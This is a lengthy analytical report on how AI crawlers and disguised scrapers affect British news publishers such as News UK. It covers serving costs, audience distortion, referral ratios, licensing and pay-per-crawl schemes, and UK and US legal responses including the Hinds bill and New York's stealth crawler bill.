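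Bots can account for a larger share of a publisher's serving costs than of its requests. A delivery network can send out a stored copy of today's front page for almost nothing, but an article from 2009 may have to come from the publisher's own servers. Bots that work through an archive request more of these old pages than readers do. Fastly's figures on stored copies, described earlier, fit this pattern. If the same is true at News UK, the fifth of requests that come from bots would account for more than a fifth of the serving cost.

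Some of this cost is avoidable. Cloudflare has argued that more than half the crawling by bots it considers legitimate is of pages that haven't changed since the last visit, according to PPC Land. In July 2026, Cloudflare began a pilot in which it tells OpenAI which pages have changed. If the pilot works, publishers' costs could fall even if AI companies don't pay them.

### Distorted audience and advertising figures

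Bots that pass as readers make an audience look bigger and less interested than it is. A newspaper that records 100,000 visits and sells 500 subscriptions would calculate a subscription rate of 0.5%. If 10,000 of those visits came from bots, the rate among people was nearly 0.56%, and the newspaper may drop an offer that was working. Advertisers lose money more directly, because they pay for views by bots. At £10 per thousand views, 50,000 of these cost £500, and an advertiser that finds out may pay the newspaper less next time.

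There is better evidence that bots load adverts than of what this costs publishers. TollBit found that AI browsers and scraping tools that pass as Chrome load a site's adverts, which fits Adalytics' findings on adverts served to bots. Neither estimated the financial damage to a publisher.

The one-fifth figure can't measure this cost, because the distortion comes from bots that News UK hasn't recognised. A publisher that identifies 20% of its traffic as automated and removes it from its audience figures has no distortion, while one that reports 5% because its software misses most bots could have a serious problem.

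### Readers who never arrive

An Ofcom survey found that one in five Britons now use AI to get news (Ponsford, 2026). Some of them would never have opened a newspaper's site, so the figure doesn't measure how many readers publishers have lost.

A survey by the consultancy DJB Strategies and the polling company Ipsos asked people what they would do after the kinds of search that matter most to British publishers. *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) reports that 41% said they would click on at least one news or media link from an ordinary Google results page, compared with 37% for Google's AI Mode and 26% for ChatGPT. People probably overstate how often they click. *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule* (Rijo, 2026) cites a study that put the click-through rate from AI Overviews at 0.9%. The survey and the study measured different things, but that doesn't seem enough to explain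 such a large gap.

The number of bot visits is almost useless for estimating this loss. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* points out that a bot may collect a page once and an AI service may then cite it in thousands of answers, or bots may collect it repeatedly without anyone ever using it. A newspaper could therefore lose thousands of readers as a result of a single visit.

AI agents could also cancel subscriptions for their users, a possibility Jackson raised at a London forum in November 2026, according to *Traffic is rented, relationships are the freehold* (Wilson-Beales, 2026). Publishers often try to keep a departing subscriber with a cheaper offer, which is unlikely to work if only software reads it. An agent might need only a handful of requests to cancel, too few to show up in a publisher's share of non-human traffic.

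### How many readers do AI services send back?

Search engines also copy articles, but they send readers in return, while AI services send very few. In one week of August 2025, Trusted Reviews received one human visit from AI services for every 1,888 scrapes. Those visitors also spent 58% less time on the site than the average user, Tobitt reported.

Figures from larger groups of publishers are less extreme. TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 covered 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. The European sites received one human visit for every 179 visits by AI bots, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. The ratio worsened from 150 bot visits per human visit in the first quarter to 227 in the second. North America's ratio was more than three times better. TollBit's co-founder thought AI companies' demand for text in many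 languages might explain the difference. That wouldn't apply to The Times or The Sun, so the European average may be a poor guide to News UK.

Cloudflare publishes a ratio for each AI company. It divides the number of pages the company's bots request by the number of page requests that list the company's service as the referrer, or source of the visit. The reader's browser or app supplies the referrer, but some leave it out, as Claude's app does. The true ratios are therefore probably lower than the published ones, by an unknown amount.

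This problem became much worse in October 2026. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) compares Cloudflare's figures with visits to SEOmator's own website, where a tag in the links also identified visitors from ChatGPT. In the week starting 13 September, 149 of 274 ChatGPT visits carried a referrer, but in the week starting 18 October only 3 of 601 did. ChatGPT was sending more people, but Cloudflare no longer counted most of them. OpenAI's ratio for September is therefore a better guide than the one for October.

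| Bots and sites | Period | Pages collected per human visit |
|---|---|---|
| AI bots, Trusted Reviews | One week, August 2025 | 1,888 |
| AI bots, TollBit's European publishers | April to June 2026 | 227 |
| Perplexity, Cloudflare's network | October 2026 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI, Cloudflare's network | September 2026 | 340 |
| OpenAI, Cloudflare's network | October 2026 | 782 (overstated) |
| Anthropic, Cloudflare's network | October 2026 | 484 |
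| Google, Cloudflare's network | October 2026 | 3.8 |

Cloudflare's ratios combine all of a company's bots, including training crawlers, which don't send readers to sites. A company can therefore have a very poor ratio because it is training a large model, even if its search product often links to sources. The ratios also cover all kinds of sites, and a single newspaper's ratio could be very different.

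### Does access bring readers, as AI companies argue?

AI companies argue that publishers gain visibility and readers by letting their bots in. Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, replied to Dicker's complaints by saying the company was looking for ways its products could "drive them value". He also pointed out that Trusted Reviews was allowing OpenAI's search crawler and could block it. Dicker answered that the bot causing the trouble was ChatGPT-User, which his site already refused.

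In September 2025, Anthropic said its new web search feature was producing a fast-growing number of referrals (Dataconomy, 2025). Later data support this. Anthropic's bots collected 47,778 pages per referral in January 2026 and 484 in October. Between July and October, the ratio fell by about three quarters, while the share of crawler traffic from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training bot, fell by about 40%. If total crawling held steady, ClaudeBot's decline explains less than half of the ratio's fall, and the rest came mainly from more referrals.

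Other evidence is mixed. According to Digiday, DataDome found that ChatGPT's users clicked through to websites 17% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, while the ChatGPT-User bot made 6% fewer visits, or about 24% more clicks per bot visit. Over the same months, TollBit's ratio for Europe got worse. Perplexity's crawling grew so much faster than its referrals between January and October that the ratio of crawls to referrals rose 36-fold.

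Even the fastest-growing referrals are far fewer than those publishers are losing from search. In late 2025 AI services supplied 0.12% of publishers' referrals and Google about 80%, according to TollBit (2026). If a publisher with 100,000 monthly referrals in those proportions lost 40% of the ones from Google, it would lose 32,000 visits a month, while AI services would send it 120. AI referrals would have to grow to about 270 times their current number to make up the loss.

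A licence seems to help a publisher get clicks from AI services, but less than it did. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that TollBit's click-through rate from AI services fell from 8.8% to 1.33% during 2025 at publishers with AI licences. At publishers without licences, the rate was 0.27% by the end of the year, about a fifth as high. The licence may not be the cause, because AI companies tend to sign deals with well-known publishers whose links people might click anyway.

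Referral figures don't count people who see a newspaper cited in a chatbot and visit its site later. The main evidence that publishers benefit in this way is Zhao and Berman's study of blocking, whose findings are uncertain for the reasons given earlier. Referrals give the AI companies' argument little support, and the benefit of visibility is largely untested.

It doesn't apply to every AI company either. Meta's bots made 9 billion requests in the second quarter of 2026 and sent back no traffic, according to TechRadar. Any compensation Meta gives publishers for their articles will therefore have to be money.

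### How much of the fall in Google traffic is due to AI?

Google sends publishers far fewer readers than it used to, but estimates of the fall vary widely. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, studied eight large UK publishing groups and found that referrals from ordinary Google search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports the AOP's projection that page views from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027.

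This projection rests on one quarterly change. A 7.1% fall repeated for ten quarters leaves 48% of the original traffic, which matches the forecast. But search traffic may be lower in spring than in winter. The data were also a year old when the AOP published them.

More recent figures are worse. Referrals from Google search fell by just over 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat quoted at the November forum. Small publishers lost up to 60%. At the AOP's rate, referrals would have fallen by about 25% over a year. Wilson-Beales warned that the size of the decline depends on the publishers and dates chosen. Ziff Davis, the American owner of PCMag and IGN, lost 37% of its Google referrals, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). AI Overviews showed its content 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks it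 received.

AI answers have probably caused some of this. Google expanded AI Overviews in the same quarter as the AOP's 7.1% fall. But Google also showed more ads alongside AI Overviews, which push publishers' links further down the page. About 26% of results pages with AI Overviews had ads in October 2025, up from 5% in March.

Visits to the million most popular websites have fallen by 12.2% since 2022, although 24% more people are online, according to SparkToro research covered by Rijo (2026) in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*. Possible reasons include AI answers, the growth of apps, a starting point inflated by the pandemic, and a revision to the estimated number of internet users. The biggest American news sites have lost about a third of their visits since a peak in 2024, Abu-Fadel noted, but that was a presidential election year and some decline would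 have followed anyway.

The survey of people's intentions also suggests that AI may not explain everything. Suppose 30 of every 100 searches moved from an ordinary Google page to ChatGPT. By the survey's percentages, the number leading to a click on a news link would fall from 41 to about 36 or 37, or around 11%. Real clicks could fall much further if people overestimate how often they click through from an AI answer. Google's new opt-out from its AI search features could provide a better test if enough publishers used it to be compared with similar ones that didn't. The test would be imperfect, because Google could still answer the same questions from other sites.

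Jackson's remark that News UK had seen no "cliff edge" from AI is plausible. The Times has some protection because 70% of its subscribers use its app, where they can find articles without Google. Direct traffic to British news brands remains comparatively strong, according to the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026), though almost all news organisations worry about losing it.

The Sun is more exposed because it depends on a mass audience. Its worldwide audience fell by a quarter in the year to June 2026. Jackson may have meant that the decline was gradual, or that AI wasn't its main cause. Either way, his remark doesn't mean that News UK's audience is stable.

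Revenue figures for British publishers don't yet show a general collapse. *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that digital revenue at 13 publishers fell by 4.55% in the first quarter of 2026. But 62% of the publishers grew, and display advertising, which might suffer early if page views disappeared, rose by 5%. Recruitment advertising had one of the steepest falls, at 45%, which a weak job market could partly explain.

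### News Corp's "woo and sue" policy

Robert Thomson, chief executive of News Corp, calls its approach to AI companies "woo and sue". News Corp offers them partnerships, but Tobitt quoted Thomson as saying "if you're stealing our stuff we are going to sue you". The company has licensed its journalism to OpenAI and Meta and is suing Perplexity.

The OpenAI licence dates from May 2024 and covers current and archived articles from News Corp's main papers, including The Times and The Sun. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. Spread evenly, $250 million would be $50 million a year, or a little over 0.5% of News Corp's revenue in the year to June 2026. That is useful income at very little extra cost, but it wouldn't make up for a serious loss of subscribers or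 advertising. News UK's share is unknown.

Two of News Corp's American businesses, Dow Jones and the New York Post, sued Perplexity in a federal court in New York in October 2024. They accuse it of copying their articles into the database it uses to answer questions, and of reproducing their text in the answers. They also say it has damaged their trademarks by attributing invented passages to their papers. Perplexity responded publicly that nobody can own facts. In August 2025 the judge refused its request to dismiss the case or move it to California. News Corp was still pursuing the case in September 2026. News UK's papers are not among the plaintiffs, so a win would help them mainly by making other AI companies more willing to pay.

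Blocking supports both halves of this policy, because a company has little reason to buy what it can take for free. The Associated Press told the November forum that it received more licensing enquiries after it began admitting only approved bots. But blocking helps only if it works, and the AI company Miso said that in tests in Denmark and Sweden its systems retrieved publishers' latest articles, some behind paywalls, in 98% of attempts. An AI company that can buy the text from a third-party scraper may decide it doesn't need a licence, unless it fears a lawsuit.

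### How charging for each visit works

A licence takes months to negotiate, and most publishers are too small to interest an AI company. Charging bots per visit is meant to let any site sell access automatically. Cloudflare launched the best-known scheme, Pay Per Crawl, as a limited trial in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) and an article by PPC Land describe its main steps.

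1. The publisher sets a price and chooses which crawlers have to pay it.
2. A crawler requests a page.
3. If the crawler hasn't agreed to pay, Cloudflare refuses the request with a "payment required" response, which can include the price and licence terms.
4. The crawler can ask again, this time accepting the price in the lines of information it sends with the request.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page and confirms the charge. The payment company Stripe handles the money.

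TollBit's bot paywall likewise lets a site set fees for AI crawlers. Both systems can collect a fee only if they recognise the bot and its operator is willing to pay. A scraper that passes as a human reader gets the page free.

As a hypothetical example, if Trusted Reviews charged a penny for each of its usual 70,000 to 100,000 daily scrapes, and every bot operator paid, it would earn between £255,000 and £365,000 a year. But operators who had to pay would stop collecting pages that hadn't changed. If those pages made up half the scrapes, the income would halve. Many operators would probably refuse to pay at all.

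Dicker has considered a much higher price. Trusted Reviews now has a notice saying that AI companies are contractually obliged to pay for access, and he could invoice them £500 per article, according to *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026). Billing every scrape at that rate would come to at least £35 million a day. The invoices make more sense as a deterrent, or as a way to start a negotiation, than as a price anyone would agree to.

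Cloudflare now thinks a crawl is a crude measure of an article's value. In July 2026 it said it was starting to turn Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when an AI service uses their work. Its first partners are two AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Ceramic.ai will pay publishers when their content appears in its results and give them data on queries and citations. Cloudflare described the arrangements as experiments, although The Next Web (2026) wrote that Cloudflare "now pays publishers" this way.

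Paying for use fits the economics better, since a page used in a thousand answers earns more than one used in none. But the publisher has to trust the AI company's count, because only that company sees all its answers. With Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare sees every request and can count them itself.

The Atlantic is testing another version with Parallel, a company that supplies web content to AI agents. Parallel's Index platform charges agents for some of the magazine's most valuable content, Abu-Fadel reported. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, said the idea came partly from noticing that agents generated much of the traffic from his own computer. Parallel could become a significant buyer. Its crawler made 4.6% of the crawler requests Cloudflare recorded in October 2026, more than Amazon's.

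An AI company that wanted to pay thousands of publishers would currently have to deal with several incompatible systems. SPUR, a coalition of publishers that includes the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, is working on shared standards for how AI companies license and use journalism. These standards would make paying easier, but they wouldn't give an unwilling company a reason to pay.

So far publishers seem to earn modest sums from AI companies. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing deals between the two in the year to July 2026, but Wilson-Beales wrote in November that licensing hadn't turned into serious money. In a show of hands at the forum, few publishers said they were selling access to agents. Miso's chief executive suggested that publishers could sell access directly to law firms, hedge funds and software companies for five- or six-figure sums, though Miso's own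 business is AI systems that use such content.

### What is one more year of an archive worth?

On the panel with Jackson, Brian Alvey of WordPress VIP asked what one more year of a newspaper's archive would be worth in the next deal if an AI company had already paid to license decades of it.

An AI company that only wants text for training may pay very little after buying a publisher's archive. A newspaper with 40 years of articles online adds about 2.5% to its archive in a year. At the same price per article, a buyer that paid $40 million for the whole archive would pay $1 million for the next year's articles. A publisher could avoid this by charging a recurring fee to use the old articles instead of selling a copy. That is difficult to enforce after training, because nobody can easily remove one newspaper's articles from a finished model.

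New articles are worth much more to a service that answers questions about current events, because last year's archive doesn't cover this morning's budget. Demand is shifting toward such services. According to SEOmator, crawling for AI search rose from 2.6% of AI bots' requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in October, and fetches for users rose from 2.2% to 3.9%. Training is still larger and stayed at about 44%.

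Alvey suggested micropayments, very small charges for each use. They would suit breaking news, because the publisher would earn most when people were asking about its story. But they would also make income unpredictable, and a rival with the same story could undercut the price. An exclusive investigation would be harder to replace, at least until other papers had reported its findings. News Corp will face Alvey's question when its OpenAI licence comes up for renewal, around 2029 if the licence runs its full five years.

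## What does the law offer a UK publisher?

UK law gives publishers strong rights against companies that copy their articles, but these are hard to enforce when a scraper hides its identity or makes its copies abroad. A bill before Parliament would require bot operators to identify themselves, though it is unlikely to pass without government support. The most practical recent change came from the competition regulator, which has required Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features.

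### Copyright and its exceptions

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies all or a substantial part of a newspaper article needs the copyright owner's permission. Storing the text on a computer counts as copying, and a few important sentences can be a substantial part. Using a crawler to save whole articles in the UK without permission therefore infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The publisher owns the copyright in what its staff write, but not always in what freelances and news agencies supply.

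The Act's exception for text and data mining, section 29A, lets someone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A university linguist with a Times subscription could copy thousands of articles to study political language, and The Times couldn't use its subscription terms to forbid it. The linguist couldn't pass the copies to an AI company, and a company training a commercial model can't rely on the exception.

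Another exception covers temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own. It lets people open a web page without infringing copyright. An AI company that deletes a page once its chatbot has answered might argue that the exception also covers its fetcher's copy. The argument would be weaker if the company kept the page to answer other people's questions.

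Newspapers have used copyright against a scraper. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, searched their sites and sent clients headlines and short extracts. In 2011 the Court of Appeal held that copyright can protect a headline on its own and that Meltwater's clients needed a licence too. But Meltwater was a known company with customers in Britain, which made it much easier to pursue than an anonymous scraper.

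Copyright protects an article's wording, not the facts in it. A chatbot that retells a Times exclusive in new words may not infringe copyright, even if The Times loses a reader as a result. The publisher usually has a stronger case against the copying of its articles that took place before the chatbot answered.

Even a successful claim may not be worth much. Courts commonly base damages on the fee a willing buyer would have paid, and can add more for flagrant copying. If that fee were £5 an article, a scraper that took 10,000 articles would owe £50,000, which might not cover the publisher's legal costs.

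### When the copying or training happens abroad

UK copyright covers copying in the UK. If a crawler in Virginia requests an article from a server in London, the AI company's lasting copy is in Virginia. American law would probably govern that copy, and it has a flexible "fair use" defence with no British equivalent.

The main British case on AI training left this problem unresolved. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the finished model there. In November 2025 the High Court rejected that argument because the model didn't store copies of Getty's pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

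A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they had memorised and could reproduce. The two courts had different evidence and applied different laws, so the rulings don't directly conflict. A UK publisher could reasonably try the German argument with articles that a chatbot repeats word for word. It would have a separate claim if an AI service showed substantial passages of its articles to readers in the UK, wherever the model was trained.

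The publisher could instead sue abroad under foreign law, as News Corp's American businesses have done against Perplexity. A large group could realistically do this, but few local newspapers could afford it.

### Database right, website terms and computer misuse

Database right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. It lasts 15 years and lets the owner stop someone from extracting a substantial part, or from repeatedly taking small parts. A searchable newspaper archive seems a good candidate, but the publisher might have to rely on what it spent organising and checking the archive, rather than on the cost of reporting and writing the articles. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that money spent creating the contents doesn't count.

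Website terms can forbid scraping or set a price for it. Tobitt reported that some publishers have replaced their old notices with contracts that allow crawling only for search, so that they can try to invoice for each scraped article without a long copyright case. But it is difficult to show that a bot's operator agreed to the terms. Terms that a subscriber accepts when opening an account are much stronger than terms linked at the bottom of a page that a bot never displays to anyone.

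A publisher could argue that a clear notice works like the prominent car park signs in *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed. But if the payment is a charge for breaking the rules, it mustn't be out of all proportion to the publisher's legitimate interest. A court might well doubt that Trusted Reviews' £500 an article meets that test for a bot that took a short product review.

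The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers criminals who use stolen passwords to enter subscribers' accounts. Its application to public articles is less certain, because publishing an article openly implies permission to visit the page. A technical block presumably gives a bot's operator notice that the bot isn't welcome, but robots.txt only contains a request, and a bot that ignores it may never have read the file.

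The Act also covers acts that are meant to impair a computer or that recklessly risk impairing one. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. It held that a company's general willingness to receive email didn't extend to a flood meant to disrupt its system. A publisher knocked offline by a scraper could use the same reasoning, though it would have to show that the operator knew the requests were unauthorised. The Act can apply when the attacker is abroad and the target computer is in Britain. But it creates criminal offences, so the publisher would usually depend on the police to find the operator.

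### The government's position

The government isn't planning to change copyright law soon. In a consultation launched in December 2024, it favoured a wide exception that would let AI companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers objected strongly. Some peers then proposed amendments to a data bill that would have forced AI developers to disclose more about the works they use. The government defeated the amendments but accepted a legal deadline to report on the subject.

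The government published the reports in March 2026. According to *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, it ruled out immediate changes and refused to commit to a timetable for its next steps. It plans to gather more evidence, study other countries' rules, support technical standards and keep licensing under review. In January, two ministers had told a parliamentary committee that nobody had yet found a workable system for opting out and making training data transparent.

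The lack of action helps publishers because UK copyright law still has no specific exception for commercial AI training, so a company that wants to do it in the UK needs a licence. But it also leaves publishers with no new right to find out what an AI company has copied.

### The Hinds bill

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP and former minister, presented the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill in June 2026. Its purpose, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), is to provide for the registration of operators of "specified automated online software" and to place duties on them. Hinds developed it with the News Media Association, the trade body for British news publishers.

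The association told InPublishing that the bill would apply to bots that "systematically access and copy content" from UK websites. The bots' operators would have to declare their identity and purpose. According to *Automated Bots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the bill wouldn't change copyright law or determine how anyone may use the data. A publisher would still have to choose whether to block a bot, allow it or negotiate a price.

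Wiggin and Pinsent Masons described the bill before Parliament had published its text. Neither firm's account covers who would keep the register, what the penalties would be, whether universities and archives would be exempt or how a bot would declare itself. The cryptographic signatures described earlier would suit declaring a bot.

News UK supports the bill. In October, Chris Longcroft, publisher of The Times and The Sunday Times, and Dominic Carter, publisher of The Sun, signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The bosses or editors of The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Daily Telegraph, the Daily Mail, the Express titles and the Daily Record also signed, along with some technology executives. *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) quoted the signatories' complaint that "unidentifiable bots are taking valuable content".

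UK Parliament listed the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 16 October. It is unclear whether MPs debated it, because Tobitt's article came out at about two o'clock that day, before a Friday sitting usually ends, and said only that the bill "was due" to be heard. When MPs run out of time on a Friday, a single objection can stop a bill from going through without debate, and its sponsor then has to pick another date. Burnham's government could also put the idea in its own bill, which would have a much better chance of becoming law.

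### Would the bill help News UK?

The bill would help most with identifiable operators that have an office and something to lose. Criminals who test stolen passwords are already breaking the law and won't sign a register. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected that identifying the people behind bots and pursuing them across borders would remain complex and expensive.

Suppose the 6% of traffic that News UK blocks comes in equal parts from scraping companies with British business, known foreign companies and operators nobody can trace. If all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third complied, half of the blocked traffic would arrive under real names. News UK could then more easily invoice those companies or start talks with them, but scraping would fall little because it was already blocking their bots.

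The gain could be larger among bots that News UK now mistakes for readers. If 5 of the 80 units of traffic it counts as human come from disguised scrapers, and the scrapers behind 2 of those 5 start using their own names, News UK could refuse them for the first time. Its reported non-human share would rise from 20% to 22% without any change in traffic. A successful law could therefore make the bot problem look worse, at least until the refused operators stopped trying.

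Much depends on whether the bill covers the scraper's customers. An AI company that is easy to find can buy articles from a third-party scraper that nobody can identify. The bill's official purpose mentions only operators. If the final text left out those who pay for scraping, an AI company might avoid the duties by hiring someone else to do it.

Hinds argued in PoliticsHome's *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026) that website owners now have a reason to block all bots, and that the bill would benefit honest operators by making openness "the best route to access". That is plausible for an archive or a small search engine that News UK's allow list has overlooked. It is less convincing for an AI company that expects to be refused or charged whenever it gives its real name. Such a company would identify itself only if it feared the penalty more than it valued the free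 articles.

Hinds also wrote that website owners can't identify or verify 99% of bots. That figure probably comes from Fastly, whose "unwanted" category includes far more than scrapers, so it is a poor estimate of how many bots the bill would affect.

### Two similar bills in the United States

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), which the state's legislature passed on 5 June 2026, would require a crawler visiting a news site to give an accurate user agent that names the software, its version and the company behind it. The crawler would also have to disclose everything the content "could be used for". An operator would break the law by using an undisclosed crawler in a way that would damage or burden the site or cause it economic harm.

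The law could protect News UK too. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, point out that a news organisation needn't be based in New York if it has at least 1,000 monthly users there. The Times and The Sun's American site almost certainly have that many.

Only the state's attorney general could seek penalties, which would be up to $15,000 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year could cost up to about $5.5 million, but Martinez and colleagues note that the bill doesn't define a single violation. The amended text gives publishers no right to sue, although Tobitt reported in June that they would be able to recover damages.

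Publishers could get a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. This is a legal order that would require an internet provider to identify a suspected violator. It might work well against a scraper that uses its own connection, but if the scraper sends its requests through someone's home connection, the provider might be able to name only that household.

It isn't clear whether the governor, Kathy Hochul, has signed the crawler bill. On 13 October, Martinez and colleagues described it as still awaiting her signature, although Bloomberg Government had run the headline *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* in June. By 23 November, Hochul had signed 40 of 61 other bills and vetoed 21, including one that would have required warnings that generative AI can be inaccurate, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). The law firm Clark Hill (2026) had expected lawmakers to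 agree changes to the crawler bill before she signed it, so a final law may differ from the version they passed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would cover every kind of website. It contains two separate bans. One covers undisclosed bots that are reasonably likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. The other forbids disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not it causes harm.

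The second ban could affect AI agents. An agent that runs in an ordinary browser may identify itself as Chrome just so that pages display properly. The draft covers only intentional disguise, so a court would have to decide whether the agent was also meant to look human.

The federal bill also holds more people responsible than New York's does, because it applies to anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone else to deploy it. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, thinks this could affect companies that hire others to gather data. British MPs could copy that wording if they want the law to cover an AI company that buys from a scraper.

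| | Hinds bill | New York bill | US House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | UK websites | News sites with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | All websites |
| Who enforces it | Not announced | State attorney general | Federal Trade Commission and the states |
| Maximum penalty | Not announced | $15,000 a day per violation | $53,000 per violation |
| Last confirmed stage | Second reading listed for 16 October 2026 | Passed by the legislature, unsigned on 13 October 2026 | In committee on 23 September 2026 |

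News Corp supports the federal bill, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), one of the bill's three sponsors. Two senators introduced their own version in November. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

### Objections from researchers, archives and technology firms

The best-developed objections concern the American bills. In August, 18 civil-society groups asked Hochul to veto New York's bill. One of them, the digital-rights organisation EFF, gave the example of The Markup, a news site that investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. The Markup's crawlers identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that it would get the same results as shoppers. If The Markup had disclosed the investigation, Amazon could have shown it different results.

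This is a good argument against requiring every bot to identify itself, but it doesn't fully apply to New York's bill, because The Markup was studying a shop and the bill protects only news sites. A researcher who collected a few hundred newspaper pages might also cause no legally recognised harm. The federal bill is a greater risk to such work because it covers all websites. The letter also describes New York as "criminalizing" automated access, but the bill provides only for civil penalties.

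The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, worries that publishers would use the disclosures to block archivists and researchers. It says AI bots strain its servers too, and it wants rules aimed at excessive scraping instead of anonymity. Such rules would help overloaded sites, but not a publisher whose articles a scraper copied without overloading its site and then sold.

Technology companies object more to the disclosure requirements. Their trade association, NetChoice, argues in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292, NY Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) that disclosing every possible later use of a page is unworkable. An archive such as Common Crawl can't know what everyone who downloads its data will do with it. NetChoice also complains that New York's definition of a crawler would cover link previews and security scanners. Read literally, the definition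 would even cover an ordinary web browser, so harmless software would rely mainly on the requirement to show harm for protection.

Hinds answers critics of his bill by saying that it "places no requirements on AI models" and doesn't tell bots what to do. This addresses the fear of heavy regulation, but not the problem of investigators who need to stay hidden. The word "systematically" in the News Media Association's summary might exclude small studies and single fetches. It would still cover most archives, which are designed to copy pages systematically, so archives whose operators had a good reason not to register would need an exemption.

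### The requirement on Google

Google is easier to regulate than an anonymous scraper because it is known to run Googlebot, the crawler that serves both its search engine and its AI features.

The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, can set rules for very large technology companies under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which is a legal status for companies with substantial and lasting market power. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of features such as AI Overviews and out of the training of Google's AI models beyond search. It also proposed that Google take steps to credit publishers properly in AI results.

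The requirement followed in June and led Google to launch the opt-out switch described earlier. TollBit (2026) grouped the requirement with New York's bill as ways to give websites more control. Its advantage for a British publisher is that it is already in force, and the authority can fine a company that breaks such a requirement up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

It applies only to Google, so publishers can't use it against OpenAI, Perplexity or a scraper disguised as Chrome. The right to withhold an article also doesn't oblige Google to pay for it. A publisher has some bargaining power if withholding its journalism makes Google's answers noticeably worse. That may be true of an exclusive investigation, but Google can easily get a football result from another site. Publishers would have more power if they all opted out together, but agreeing to do so could break competition law.
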